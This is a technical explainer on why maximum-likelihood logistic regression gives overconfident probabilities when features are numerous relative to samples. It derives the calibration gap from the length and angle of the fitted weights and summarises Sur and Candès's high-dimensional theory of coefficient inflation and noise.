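# Overconfidence in high-dimensional logistic regression and the ratio of features to samples

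## Logistic regression, calibration and the ratio of features to samples

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a set of measured features. For example, it can estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from their age, blood pressure and test results. When there are many features relative to the number of samples, the fitted probabilities tend to be overconfident, meaning they are too close to 1 for likely outcomes and too close to 0 for unlikely ones.

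Logistic regression can be overconfident even when the model is correct. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 samples with 800 features each from a logistic model, then fitted a logistic model to them by maximum likelihood. The fitted coefficients scattered around roughly 1.5 times the true ones. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, derived a formula for how often cases with a given predicted probability are actually positive. With Sur and Candès's values, the formula implies that new cases to which the fitted model assigns a 90% probability are positive only about 69% of the time. With 400 features instead of 800, the figure is about 81%.

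This overconfidence conflicts with logistic regression's reputation for good calibration. *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the user guide of the popular Python library scikit-learn, describes logistic regression as more likely to give well-calibrated predictions by itself. Overconfidence is supposed to be a problem with bigger models, not with a logistic regression that has five samples for every weight. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives deep neural networks and gradient-boosted trees as the common cases, and Bai and colleagues cite an image classifier with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%.

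### The model and the fit

Each input x is a list of d numbers, and each label y is 0 or 1. The model multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is the score, w·x, which the logistic function σ turns into a probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(w·x), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2.2 gives 90% and a score of 4.6 gives 99%. Negative scores give the complementary probabilities, so a score of −2.2 gives 10%. The true weights, w⋆, are the weights that generate the labels. The model is well-specified if the labels are in fact generated this way.

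Fitting means choosing w from n training samples. The usual criterion is the logistic loss, which for a sample with score s and label y is

log(1 + e^s) − y·s

The log loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. A 90% prediction has a loss of 0.105 if it comes true and 2.303 if it does not. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the weight vector ŵ that minimises the total loss on the training data, with no penalty on large weights.

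There is a respectable argument that this ought to produce honest probabilities. The logistic loss is "proper", meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, so with unlimited data and a well-specified model the minimum sits at w⋆. The scikit-learn guide gives a more specific reason, the balance property. At the minimum the derivatives of the loss vanish, which gives

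Σᵢ (σ(ŵ·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ = 0

If one of the features is a constant (an intercept), the predicted probabilities on the training data therefore add up to the number of positive labels. Multiplying the equation by ŵ also shows that scaling the fitted scores up or down cannot lower the training loss, so the model's predictions on the training data show no sign of being too extreme overall. But overconfidence concerns predictions on new inputs, and the equation gives no guarantee for those.

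Logistic regression can also be miscalibrated because the true probability doesn't follow a logistic curve. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature. Half the inputs have label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 therefore rises in two steps, from 0 to one half to 1. No logistic curve can match these steps, so the best fit is badly calibrated even with infinite data. In Sur and Candès's simulation, the true probability does follow a logistic curve, and the miscalibration would disappear if the number of samples kept growing while the number of features stayed at 800.

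### Measuring overconfidence

The calibration gap at level p is p minus the true frequency of label 1 among inputs that receive the prediction p. Here are made-up results for 1,000 new inputs:

| Predicted probability | Inputs | Inputs with label 1 | Frequency of label 1 | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 70 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
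| 0.9 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

This model is overconfident in every row. A positive gap above one half, or a negative gap below it, means that the prediction is too far from one half. If the signs were reversed, the model would be underconfident, a fault that *Goodness-of-Fit Tests* associates with heavily regularised models, whose fitting procedure keeps the weights small. The calibration error, which is the average size of the gap over all inputs, is 0.08 here. The average prediction and the overall frequency of label 1 are both 0.5, so comparing only these averages would not reveal the overconfidence.

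Real models rarely output the same probability twice, so people who estimate calibration error from data usually group similar predictions into bins. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025), the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and a forecaster reports each of them exactly. Without bins, each forecast is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the measured calibration error of this perfect forecaster is at least one third. The theory of logistic regression mostly avoids this problem because, with Gaussian features, Bai and colleagues can compute the calibration gap directly from the weights, without a test set.

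### Calibrated but uninformative

Suppose a second model assigns 0.5 to all 1,000 inputs in the table. Its calibration error is zero, but its predictions don't distinguish between inputs. The overconfident model predicts better, with an average squared difference between predictions and outcomes of 0.194, compared with 0.25 for the constant model.

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a less extreme case. A classifier gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them do have cancer, so the calibration gap is zero. But the group may contain two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. Each person's predicted risk is then off by 0.4.

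The quantity that registers this is the probability error, the mean squared distance between the predicted probability p̂ of each input and its true probability q. It splits in two. Writing c for the average true probability among inputs that share a prediction,

E(p̂ − q)² = E(p̂ − c)² + E(c − q)²

The first term is miscalibration. The second, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the grouping loss, measures how much the true probabilities differ among inputs that receive the same prediction. In the cancer example the first term is 0 and the second is 0.16. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss itself in a similar way and shows that the calibration part is exactly the amount that the best possible adjustment of the predictions could remove. Adjusting the predictions cannot recover the differences that the second term measures.

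The term "calibration error" can mislead here, because *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the probability error. By that definition, the constant forecaster above is poorly calibrated whenever the true probabilities vary.

Scarce data limit how much a model can learn, but they need not make its probabilities miscalibrated. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, compared logistic regression with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. They proved that this predictor has no calibration gap at any confidence level, however few the samples. With little data, its probabilities move towards 50%. However,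 it requires knowing how the data arise, including the noise level, which practitioners seldom do. In one of their settings, with ten samples per feature, unpenalised logistic regression was overconfident even though it misclassified 17.4% of new inputs, almost the same as the Bayes-optimal predictor's 17.3%.

### The ratio κ and the two limits

The ratio of features to samples is κ = d/n. Sur and Candès's 800 features and 4,000 samples give κ = 0.2, and the familiar advice to collect ten samples per feature amounts to κ = 0.1. Some researchers, including Clarté and colleagues, use n/d instead.

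The signal strength γ also matters, alongside κ. It is the standard deviation of the true score w⋆·x across inputs, and it equals the length of w⋆ when the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1. γ determines how predictable the labels are. When γ = 0, both labels are equally likely for every input. When γ² = 5, the value used for the 69% figure, about 95% of inputs have true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989, and many cases are near-certain while many others are doubtful.

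Textbook theory holds the number of features d fixed and lets the number of samples n grow. In that limit, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate, multiplied by √n, follows a normal distribution centred on zero, which is why students learn that the estimate is nearly unbiased. Bai and colleagues point out that the calibration gap at any confidence level is then about as likely to be negative as positive, and that it shrinks like 1/√n. The textbook limit therefore gives no reason to expect systematic overconfidence.

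The alternative is the proportional regime, in which n and d grow together and κ stays at a fixed positive value. γ is also fixed, so that the labels do not become trivially easy or impossible to predict. With features of variance 1, the squared error in each weight is of order 1/n, so the total over all d weights is of order d/n. This total goes to zero as n grows if d is fixed, but it does not shrink in the proportional regime, because the number of weights grows with the number of samples. Bai and colleagues proved that in this regime, for small κ, the calibration gap converges to a positive value for every p above one half.

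A real dataset has a fixed n and d, so the better limit to use is the one that approximates it more closely. Sur and Candès compared the two at κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5. The average inflation factor of the coefficients is 1 under the textbook limit and 1.1678 under the proportional limit. In a simulation with only 200 features and 2,000 samples, it was 1.1703, so the textbook approximation is already the wrong one to use at that size.

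### Fewer features than samples, separable data, more features than samples

Discussions of overconfidence often run together three conditions that need separate names.

The mildest condition is that there are fewer features than samples (d < n). This sounds safe, and it is what people usually mean when they call a model small relative to its data.

Training data are separable when some hyperplane puts every sample with label 1 on one side and every sample with label 0 on the other. The MLE then does not exist, because scaling up a weight vector that classifies every sample correctly always lowers the training loss. During training, the loss approaches zero and the weights grow without bound. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, stress that this can happen with d well below n. For coin-flip labels and very large samples, a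 result that goes back to Thomas Cover puts the threshold for separability at κ = d/n = 1/2, and a stronger signal lowers this threshold.

A model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than samples, which for logistic regression means d > n. Wu and colleagues show that when the n training inputs are linearly independent, as they almost surely are for Gaussian features with d ≥ n, some weight vector reproduces any given set of labels exactly, so the data are separable. Data can also be separable when d < n. With 1,000 features, 1,500 samples and coin-flip labels, for example, they almost certainly are. With 4,000 samples they almost certainly are not, and the MLE exists. Sur and Candès's simulation also has more samples than features and data that are not separable, so neither weights growing without bound nor a surplus of parameters can explain its overconfidence.

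Researchers have proposed four explanations for this overconfidence. The first is that the training data are separable, so nothing stops the weights from growing until every probability is close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues argue that the ordinary error of estimating many weights at once is enough to cause overconfidence, even when the model is correct and there are far more samples than features. Medical statisticians usually attribute it to maximum likelihood overfitting and exaggerating the coefficients. The predicted risks are then too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, a pattern described in the 2019 article *Calibration*. Wu and colleagues' results support a fourth view, that overconfidence comes from running the fit to its end without a penalty or early stopping to limit the weights.

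## How the length and direction of the fitted weights set the probabilities

In each of these explanations, the fitted weight vector is too long, points in the wrong direction, or both. Bai and colleagues derived a formula for the calibration gap that these two errors produce. The formula is exact for Gaussian features, with any number of samples and any method of choosing the weights, so it applies to a penalised fit or an arbitrary guess as well as to the MLE.

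### Deriving the calibration gap

Suppose the features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, there is no intercept, and a new input x has label 1 with probability σ(w⋆·x). The fitted weights w have length R and make an angle θ with w⋆. What fraction of the new inputs to which this classifier assigns probability p have label 1?

All of these inputs have the same fitted score. Inverting the logistic function gives

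w·x = σ⁻¹(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

which is 2.2 when p = 0.9.

Now split x into a part along the fitted weights and a part orthogonal to them. With u = w/R, the unit vector in the fitted direction,

x = (u·x) u + x⊥

The score w·x = R(u·x) depends only on the component of x along u, so all inputs with predicted probability p have u·x = σ⁻¹(p)/R. Perpendicular components of a standard Gaussian vector are independent, so x⊥ has the same distribution among these inputs as in the whole population.

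The true weights also have a part along u and a part orthogonal to it:

w⋆ = γ cos θ · u + γ sin θ · v

where v is a unit vector orthogonal to u. Taking the product with x gives the true score:

w⋆·x = (γ cos θ / R)·σ⁻¹(p) + γ sin θ·Z

Here Z = v·x is a standard normal variable. The true frequency of label 1 is the average of σ(w⋆·x) over Z, so the calibration gap at level p is

**p − E[σ((γ cos θ / R)·σ⁻¹(p) + γ sin θ·Z)]**

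Multiplying a fitted score by γ cos θ / R gives the average true score of the inputs that share it. Dividing the fitted score σ⁻¹(p) by R gives an input's distance from the decision boundary, the hyperplane where the classifier predicts 50%. The average true score rises by γ cos θ for each unit of that distance.

The term γ sin θ·Z is the part of the true score that comes from a direction orthogonal to the fitted weights. Two patients with the same predicted risk of heart disease may differ in some combination of test results that changes the true risk but not the fitted score. The prediction can at best match the average true risk among patients with that score.

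Real features are usually correlated. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, give the same distribution of the true score for Gaussian features with any covariance matrix Σ. Lengths and angles are then defined using Σ, so that R² = wᵀΣw. R is the standard deviation of the fitted score across inputs, and cos θ is the correlation between the fitted and true scores.

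### Length errors and angle errors

Suppose first that the fitted weights have the right direction (θ = 0) but the wrong length. Then there is no hidden variation, and the gap reduces to p − σ((γ/R)·σ⁻¹(p)). If γ = 2 and R = 3, every fitted score is 1.5 times the true score. Inputs with a 90% prediction have a true score of 1.46 instead of 2.2, and 81.2% of them have label 1. These inputs lie closer to the decision boundary than they would if the fitted weights had the right length, and labels are harder to predict there.

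If the length is right (R = γ = 2) but the direction is off by 30 degrees, the true frequency is below the predicted 90% for two reasons. The multiplier falls to cos 30° = 0.87, which alone would reduce the frequency to 87.0%. Hidden variation, with a standard deviation of γ sin 30° = 1, reduces it further, to 83.3%.

It may seem odd that hidden variation has any effect, given that its average is zero. The reason is the shape of the logistic curve. Starting from a true score of 1.90, or 87.0%, an upward shift of 1 raises the probability to 94.8%, while a downward shift of 1 lowers it to 71.2%. The average of the two is 83.0%. For any positive score the curve is steeper on the side nearer zero, so a downward shift always costs more than an equal upward shift gains. Averaging over hidden variation therefore moves the true frequency towards one half. (Below one half everything is mirrored, and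 the effect is again towards the middle.)

Here are several fits for γ = 2, each judged on the inputs to which it gives a 90% prediction:

| Fitted length R | Angle θ | Multiplier | Standard deviation of hidden variation | True frequency of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 0° | 0.67 | 0 | 81.2% |
| 2 | 30° | 0.87 | 1 | 83.3% |
| 3 | 30° | 0.58 | 1 | 74.3% |
| 1.73 | 30° | 1 | 1 | 86.6% |
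| 1.47 | 30° | 1.18 | 1 | 90.2% |

The third row shows that even rescaling the fitted weights to the true length of w⋆ would leave the classifier overconfident. This holds for every γ, every p above one half and every angle between 0 and 90 degrees, because at R = γ the multiplier is cos θ, which is less than 1, and hidden variation can only lower the true frequency further.

In the fifth row, R = γ cos θ, the length of the projection of w⋆ onto the fitted direction. The multiplier is then exactly 1, so the fitted score equals the average true score, but the classifier is still overconfident because of the hidden variation. To get the probabilities right, the multiplier has to exceed 1 by enough to make up for that variation. A calibrated fit must therefore be shorter than the projection of w⋆, and so shorter than w⋆ itself.

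### Probit labels and a formula for hand calculation

The average over Z has no closed form for the logistic function σ, but it does have one if the labels follow a probit curve, which replaces σ with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Clarté and colleagues studied this case. In their setup, label 1 has probability Φ(w⋆·x/τ), where τ is the noise level, and the fitted model is still a logistic regression.

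A probit label is equivalent to adding noise to the true score and checking the sign. That is, the label is 1 exactly when w⋆·x + τξ is positive, where ξ is another standard normal variable. Among inputs with prediction p, this sum is Gaussian with mean (γ cos θ / R)·σ⁻¹(p) and variance γ² sin² θ + τ². The probability that it is positive is Φ of the mean divided by the standard deviation, so the calibration gap is

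p − Φ( (γ cos θ / R)·σ⁻¹(p) / √(τ² + γ² sin² θ) )

Clarté and colleagues state this result for γ = 1, and in their formula hidden variation has the same effect as additional label noise. The result also shows how the Bayes-optimal predictor is calibrated. In the proportional limit, its weights have length γ cos θ, and it divides its score by √(τ² + γ² sin² θ), whereas a predictor using w⋆ would divide by τ. The added term γ² sin² θ accounts for the error in the direction of its weights.

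With probit labels, no amount of data makes logistic regression perfectly calibrated, because the probit and logistic curves have different shapes. Clarté and colleagues found that at τ = 0.5, as the number of samples per feature grows without limit, the calibration gap vanishes only at p ≈ 0.937. The fit is overconfident between one half and that level and slightly underconfident above it. The remaining miscalibration comes from misspecification, because the angle between the fitted and true weights goes to zero in this limit.

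The curves are similar enough, though, for the probit result to give a good approximation in the logistic case. At zero, σ(a) has slope 1/4 and Φ(λa) has slope λ/√(2π). These are equal when λ = √(π/8) ≈ 0.63. With that choice the two curves differ by at most 0.02 anywhere, according to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021). As the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, averaging a probit curve over a Gaussian gives another probit curve with a smaller argument, and the reduction grows with the variance. Converting back to the logistic function at the end gives

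E[σ(m + sZ)] ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

Converting back is optional, since Φ is easy to compute, but *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) reports that it tends to improve the result, perhaps because the logistic function has thicker tails. In the 30-degree example, where m = 1.90 and s = 1, stopping at Φ gives 84.4% and converting back gives 83.4%, while the exact answer is 83.3%. *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings* (2017) derives another option, which matches the variances of the two distributions instead of the slopes at zero. This replaces π/8 ≈ 0.39 with 3/π² ≈ 0.30 and gives 84.1% in the same example.

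With m and s filled in, the calibration gap for logistic labels is approximately

p − σ( γ cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) / (R √(1 + (π/8) γ² sin² θ)) )

### The calibrating length

The approximate gap is zero at every level p if the factor in front of σ⁻¹(p) equals 1. Solving for R gives the calibrating length:

**R = γ cos θ / √(1 + (π/8) γ² sin² θ)**

The numerator is the length of the projection of w⋆, and the square root corrects for hidden variation. For γ = 2, the calibrating length is 1.84 at an angle of 15 degrees, 1.47 at 30, 1.06 at 45 and 0.68 at 60. At 90 degrees it is zero, because the fitted score has no relation to the labels and the only calibrated prediction is 50% for everyone.

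For logistic labels, no single length of the fitted weights makes the predictions exactly right at every probability level, but the error is small. With γ = 2, θ = 30° and R = 1.47, predictions of 60%, 90% and 99% correspond to true frequencies of 59.8%, 90.2% and 99.3%. If the labels and the predictions both use a probit curve, a result by Li and Sur implies that a single length is exactly right at every level.

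A stronger signal makes a given angle more harmful, because hidden variation is proportional to γ. As γ grows, the calibrating length at 30 degrees levels off at about 2.8. So even if the features completely determined the labels, a classifier that was 30 degrees off would need fairly short weights to be calibrated.

Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, arrive at a shortened vector from another starting point. They hold the fitted direction fixed and ask which length r minimises the expected logistic loss on new data. The answer satisfies

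q(r) = cos θ · q(γ), where q(r) = E[Z·σ(rZ)]

Since q is increasing, r must be less than γ whenever the fitted direction differs from the true one. For γ = 2 and θ = 30°, the solution is again 1.47 to two decimals. For logistic labels, minimising expected loss along a fixed direction is not quite equivalent to removing the calibration gap, but the difference here is negligible.

They also prove that for γ of at least 1 and small angles, the shortfall γ − r is of order γ³(1 − cos θ). Expanding the calibrating length for small angles gives a similar expression for the shortfall, (γ + (π/8)γ³)(1 − cos θ). The γ term comes from the projection and the γ³ term comes from hidden variation. The γ³ term is larger once γ exceeds about 1.6.

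The MLE also minimises logistic loss, yet in high dimensions it tends to be longer than w⋆. Chen and Mazumdar point out that if one set of samples determines the direction and a fresh set determines the length, the length underestimates γ, as calibration requires. If the same samples determine both, the result is the MLE. Its direction is already adapted to the noise in those samples, so larger scores fit them better than they would fit new data. Because the calibrating length is below γ, an MLE that is 10% longer than w⋆ is more than 10% too long for its probabilities to be calibrated.

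The calibrating length also depends on how the data arise. Berta and colleagues analyse a model in which each class has its own Gaussian distribution, with the same within-class covariance in both. In this model, rescaling the weights to length γ cos θ removes the calibration error completely, with no square-root correction. The derivation above does not apply because the features as a whole follow a mixture of two Gaussians. In both models, a fit in the wrong direction should be shorter than w⋆, but by different amounts.

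### What depends on length and what depends on direction

For Gaussian features, the fitted score and the true score of a new input are jointly Gaussian, with standard deviations R and γ and correlation cos θ. So for a given γ, any quantity that involves only the predicted probability, the true probability and the label of new inputs depends on the training data only through R and θ. These quantities include the calibration gap at every level, the calibration error, the probability error and the expected log loss. Two fits with the same R and θ have identical calibration curves, even if their weights are wrong on completely different features. This result does not apply to the training loss, which is computed on the same samples used to fit the weights.

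R affects the calibration error in two ways: it changes the gap at each level and how often each level occurs. About 27% of inputs get a prediction above 90% or below 10% when R = 2, compared with about 46% when R = 3.

Accuracy does not depend on R at all. The classifier predicts label 1 when w·x is positive, and multiplying w by a positive number never changes the sign. Nor does it change the order in which the classifier ranks inputs. For a given γ, accuracy depends only on the angle. With probit labels there is again a closed form, and the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong is

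(1/π) · arccos( γ cos θ / √(γ² + τ²) )

This explains why unpenalised logistic regression and the Bayes-optimal predictor had nearly equal error rates in the experiment by Clarté and colleagues with ten samples per feature. With γ = 1 and τ = 0.5, both error rates correspond to an angle of about 17 degrees. The two predictors point in almost equally good directions, and the logistic fit is overconfident mainly because its weights are too long for that angle, which measuring accuracy could not have revealed.

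## How the ratio changes the length and direction of the fit

The calibration gap depends on the fitted length R and the angle θ. For the MLE, both are random because they depend on the training set. In the proportional regime, they converge to constants that depend only on κ and γ. These limits follow from Sur and Candès's theory of the individual coefficients.

### Inflation and noise in each coefficient

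For independent Gaussian features, and data that are not separable, Sur and Candès proved that in the limit the coefficients behave as if

fitted coefficient = α⋆ · true coefficient + σ⋆ Z

where Z is standard normal noise, uncorrelated with the true coefficients. (The star distinguishes the noise level σ⋆ from the logistic function σ.) Strictly speaking, the result concerns averages over all d coefficients, such as the average squared error. These averages converge to what they would be if the equation held exactly. Textbook theory has the same form, but with an inflation factor of 1 and a lower noise level.

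The value of σ⋆ depends on the scale of the features. Sur and Candès give each feature a variance of 1/n instead of 1, so with 4,000 samples a typical coefficient is 10 instead of 0.16. Dividing the coefficients and σ⋆ by √n gives their values for features of variance 1. The inflation factor, R and θ are the same on both scales.

For the simulation in the first section, where κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, the theory gives α⋆ = 1.499, in line with the observed inflation. In another simulation of the same size and signal strength, half of the true coefficients are close to 7 and the other half are exactly zero. With these coefficients fixed, Sur and Candès generated 10,000 datasets and fitted the model to each. The fitted values of the zero coefficients had a standard deviation of about 4.75. The theory gives 4.744, and the textbook formula gives 2.66. The standard error that ordinary statistical software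 reported for one of these coefficients stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 fits, so practitioners would not have noticed the extra variation.

To see how large a dataset has to be before the limit is accurate, Sur and Candès ran 68,000 simulations at each of three sizes, with κ = 0.1 and the same γ:

| | Limit | 200 features, 2,000 samples | 400 features, 4,000 samples | 800 features, 8,000 samples |
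|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation factor | 1.1678 | 1.1703 | 1.1687 | 1.1681 |
| Noise level | 3.3466 | 3.3567 | 3.3519 | 3.3489 |

Even the smallest dataset gives results within 0.3% of the limit, and the difference in the noise level roughly halves each time the dataset doubles. The textbook noise level depends on γ but not on κ, so it is 2.66 here too. The actual noise level is therefore 26% higher than the textbook value at κ = 0.1 and 78% higher at κ = 0.2.

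### From coefficients to length and angle

With features of variance 1/n, the squared length R² is the sum of the squared fitted coefficients divided by n. Substituting the equation for the coefficients splits this sum into three parts:

- The squares of the inflated true coefficients contribute α⋆²γ², because the sum of the squared true coefficients divided by n is γ².
- The products of true coefficients and noise contribute nothing in the limit, because the two are uncorrelated.
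- The squared noise contributes σ⋆² for each of d coefficients. Dividing by n gives (d/n)σ⋆² = κσ⋆².

This gives the length. The angle comes from the same substitution in the inner product of the fitted and true weights, which is α⋆γ² in the limit:

**R² = α⋆²γ² + κσ⋆²**

**cos θ = α⋆γ / R**

The fitted vector is the hypotenuse of a right triangle. One leg runs along w⋆ and has length α⋆γ, and the other is perpendicular to w⋆ and has length √κ·σ⋆.

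*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) showed that the part of the MLE perpendicular to the true weights w⋆ points in a uniformly random direction among those perpendicular to w⋆, and that this is exact for every n and d. Independent Gaussian features have the same distribution after any rotation. A rotation around w⋆ also leaves the true weights unchanged, so it cannot change the distribution of the MLE, and the perpendicular part has no preferred direction.

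Bai and colleagues print the formula for R without the factor γ², which appears in both this derivation and Chen and Mazumdar's version. The two versions are the same when γ = 1, as in Bai and colleagues' simulations, but for κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, leaving out the factor would give a length of 2.60 instead of 3.97.

Inflation alone does not affect the angle, which depends only on the ratio of noise to inflation. At κ = 0.2 this ratio is 4.744/1.499 = 3.16, not much above the textbook 2.66. The actual angle is about 32 degrees, and the same formulas give 28 with the textbook values, so textbook theory does not badly underestimate the error in direction. People usually apply the theory to one coefficient at a time, and an error of 2.66 in a coefficient of 10 looks tolerable, but over 800 coefficients such errors add up to 28 degrees. Textbook theory underestimates the length much more, since the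 same calculation gives 2.53 and the actual value is 3.97.

### What the predictions mean at κ = 0.1 and κ = 0.2

With R and θ known, the formula for the calibration gap gives the true frequency of label 1 at any predicted probability. For γ² = 5, so a true length of 2.24:

| | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length along w⋆ (α⋆γ) | 2.61 | 3.35 |
| Length perpendicular to w⋆ (√κ·σ⋆) | 1.06 | 2.12 |
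| Fitted length R | 2.82 | 3.97 |
| Angle θ | 22.1° | 32.3° |
| Multiplier γ cos θ / R | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of hidden variation (γ sin θ) | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| True frequency when the prediction is 90% | 80.5% | 69.4% |
| True frequency when the prediction is 99% | 95.6% | 85.2% |

We can check the 69.4% from the fitted score, which is 2.197 for a prediction of 90%. Multiplying by 0.476 gives an average true score of 1.047, which would mean a frequency of 74.0% if every true score equaled that average. But the true scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.196, and averaging the logistic function over this variation lowers the frequency to 69.4%.

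The overconfidence of the 99% predictions matters more because the model makes so many of them. At κ = 0.2, the model gives about 25% of new inputs a probability above 99% or below 1%, while only 4% of inputs have true probabilities that extreme.

At κ = 0.2, the fit's excess length accounts for a bit more than half of the gap between the predicted probability of 90% and the true frequency, and the angle accounts for the rest. Shrinking the fit to the true length of 2.24 while keeping its direction would raise the true frequency from 69.4% to 81.4%. By the approximation for the calibrating length, weights at an angle of 32 degrees would need a length of about 1.51 to be calibrated. The MLE is 2.6 times that length at κ = 0.2, and 1.5 times its calibrating length at κ = 0.1.

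So the inflation factor α⋆ understates the overconfidence, and dividing the weights by it doesn't fully correct the predictions. Sur and Candès propose this correction, using an estimate of α⋆, and describe the corrected predictions as fairly unbiased. In their plot against the true probabilities, the corrected predictions no longer bunch near 0 and 1. But dividing the κ = 0.2 weights by 1.499 leaves a length of 2.65, and events given a corrected prediction of 90% still happen only 77.6% of the time.

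Both findings are correct because they average over different groups of inputs. The plot groups inputs with the same true score. Noise makes their corrected scores differ, but the average of those scores equals the true score. Calibration groups inputs with the same corrected score. When that score is high, more of the inputs have positive noise than negative, so their average true score is only 0.71 times the corrected score. Similarly, students with the best marks in one exam do less well on average in the next.

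### Leaving out one sample

Where do α⋆ and σ⋆ come from? The easiest way in is to remove one sample from the training data, refit the model and compute the sample's score S. This left-out score is an honest one, since the sample had no influence on it. Now put the sample back. Its score moves towards its own label, to a training score t that satisfies

t = S + λ⋆(y − σ(t))

The term in brackets is the residual, the difference between the label and the fitted probability. The third unknown of the theory, λ⋆, measures how far a sample shifts its own score per unit of residual. This amount could vary from sample to sample, but with many Gaussian features it is nearly the same for all samples because it sums many small contributions, one per feature.

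The training score appears on both sides of the equation, so finding it takes a small calculation. The proximal operator is the name for the solution:

prox(z) = the value of t that minimises λ⋆ log(1 + e^t) + ½(t − z)²

The first term is the logistic loss of a sample with label 0, weighted by λ⋆, and the second penalises moving away from z. A sample with label 0 has training score prox(S), and a sample with label 1 has training score prox(S + λ⋆).

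At κ = 0.1 and γ² = 5, Sur and Candès give λ⋆ = 0.9605. Suppose a model fitted without a certain sample gives that sample a 90% probability of having label 1. Including the sample in the training data raises this probability to 90.8% if its label is 1 and lowers it to 80.6% if its label is 0. The model's mistakes therefore look milder on the training data than on new data. This is why the fit can be much too extreme on new inputs even when it passes the first section's check that no rescaling of the scores lowers the training loss.

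### The three equations

Write T for the true score of a sample, S for its left-out score, t for its training score and r = y − σ(t) for its residual. In the limit, T and S are jointly Gaussian. T has variance γ², S has variance α⋆²γ² + κσ⋆² (which is R²), and their covariance is α⋆γ². The label y is 1 with probability σ(T). The three unknowns then solve

σ⋆² = (λ⋆/κ)² · E[r²]

0 = E[T · r]

1 − κ = E[1 / (1 + λ⋆ σ′(t))]

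where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Sur and Candès write each average for samples with label 0 only and double it, which is equivalent because the two labels are mirror images. The solution is unique, and it exists only for combinations of κ and γ where the MLE itself exists in the limit.

The first equation gives the noise in the fitted coefficients. If a feature has no effect on the labels, its fitted coefficient is λ⋆/κ times the sum, over all samples, of the feature's value times the residual from a fit without that feature. This sum is due only to chance, and when the features have variance 1/n, its variance is the average squared residual. The factor λ⋆/κ is large when the training loss is flat, so a small chance correlation can change the coefficient a lot.

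Solving this equation for E[r²] at κ = 0.1 gives an average squared residual of 0.121, compared with 0.141 for the true weights. The MLE thus fits its training data better than the true weights do, which on its own would make the coefficients less noisy. But the factor λ⋆/κ rises from its textbook value of 7.1 to 9.6, because more extreme scores put more samples on the flat parts of the logistic curve. This rise outweighs the smaller residuals, so the noise increases.

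The second equation explains the inflation. The derivatives of the training loss are zero at the MLE, and taking their product with w⋆ shows that the residuals are uncorrelated with the true scores. Suppose the fitted scores were the true scores plus noise, with no inflation. The noise would scatter them along the logistic curve, and since the curve flattens at both ends, the average fitted probability would rise too slowly with the true score. Samples with a true score of 2, for example, would have label 1 more often than the fitted probabilities implied. Stretching the scores would then lower the training loss until the correlation was gone. The noise in the direction therefore also makes the fit too long along w⋆. More stretching puts more samples on the flat parts of the curve, which increases the noise again, so the inflation and the noise both grow faster than κ.

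The third equation sets λ⋆. When the left-out score S rises by a small amount, the training score rises by 1/(1 + λ⋆σ′(t)) of that amount. The remaining fraction is the sample's leverage, the share of its fitted score that its own label determines. The equation makes the average leverage equal to κ. In linear regression the leverages of the n samples add up to d, and the same holds here. With 800 features and 4,000 samples, a sample's label determines on average a fifth of its fitted score.

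### The proof by message passing

The argument above is a heuristic, since it takes for granted that the left-out scores are Gaussian and that λ⋆ is the same for all samples. Sur and Candès base their proof on approximate message passing, a family of iterative algorithms whose behaviour on large random problems mathematicians can calculate exactly. The steps are these:

1. They construct an algorithm that alternates between updating the weights from the residuals and recomputing the scores. Each time it recomputes the scores, it subtracts every sample's pull on its own score. The remaining scores behave like left-out scores, so they are jointly Gaussian with the true scores.
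2. Because of this, two numbers describe the weights after each round, an inflation factor and a noise level. A simple recursion gives the next round's numbers from the current ones, and its fixed point is the solution of the three equations.
3. They start the algorithm at weights that already have inflation α⋆ and noise σ⋆, so that these numbers stay the same in every round.
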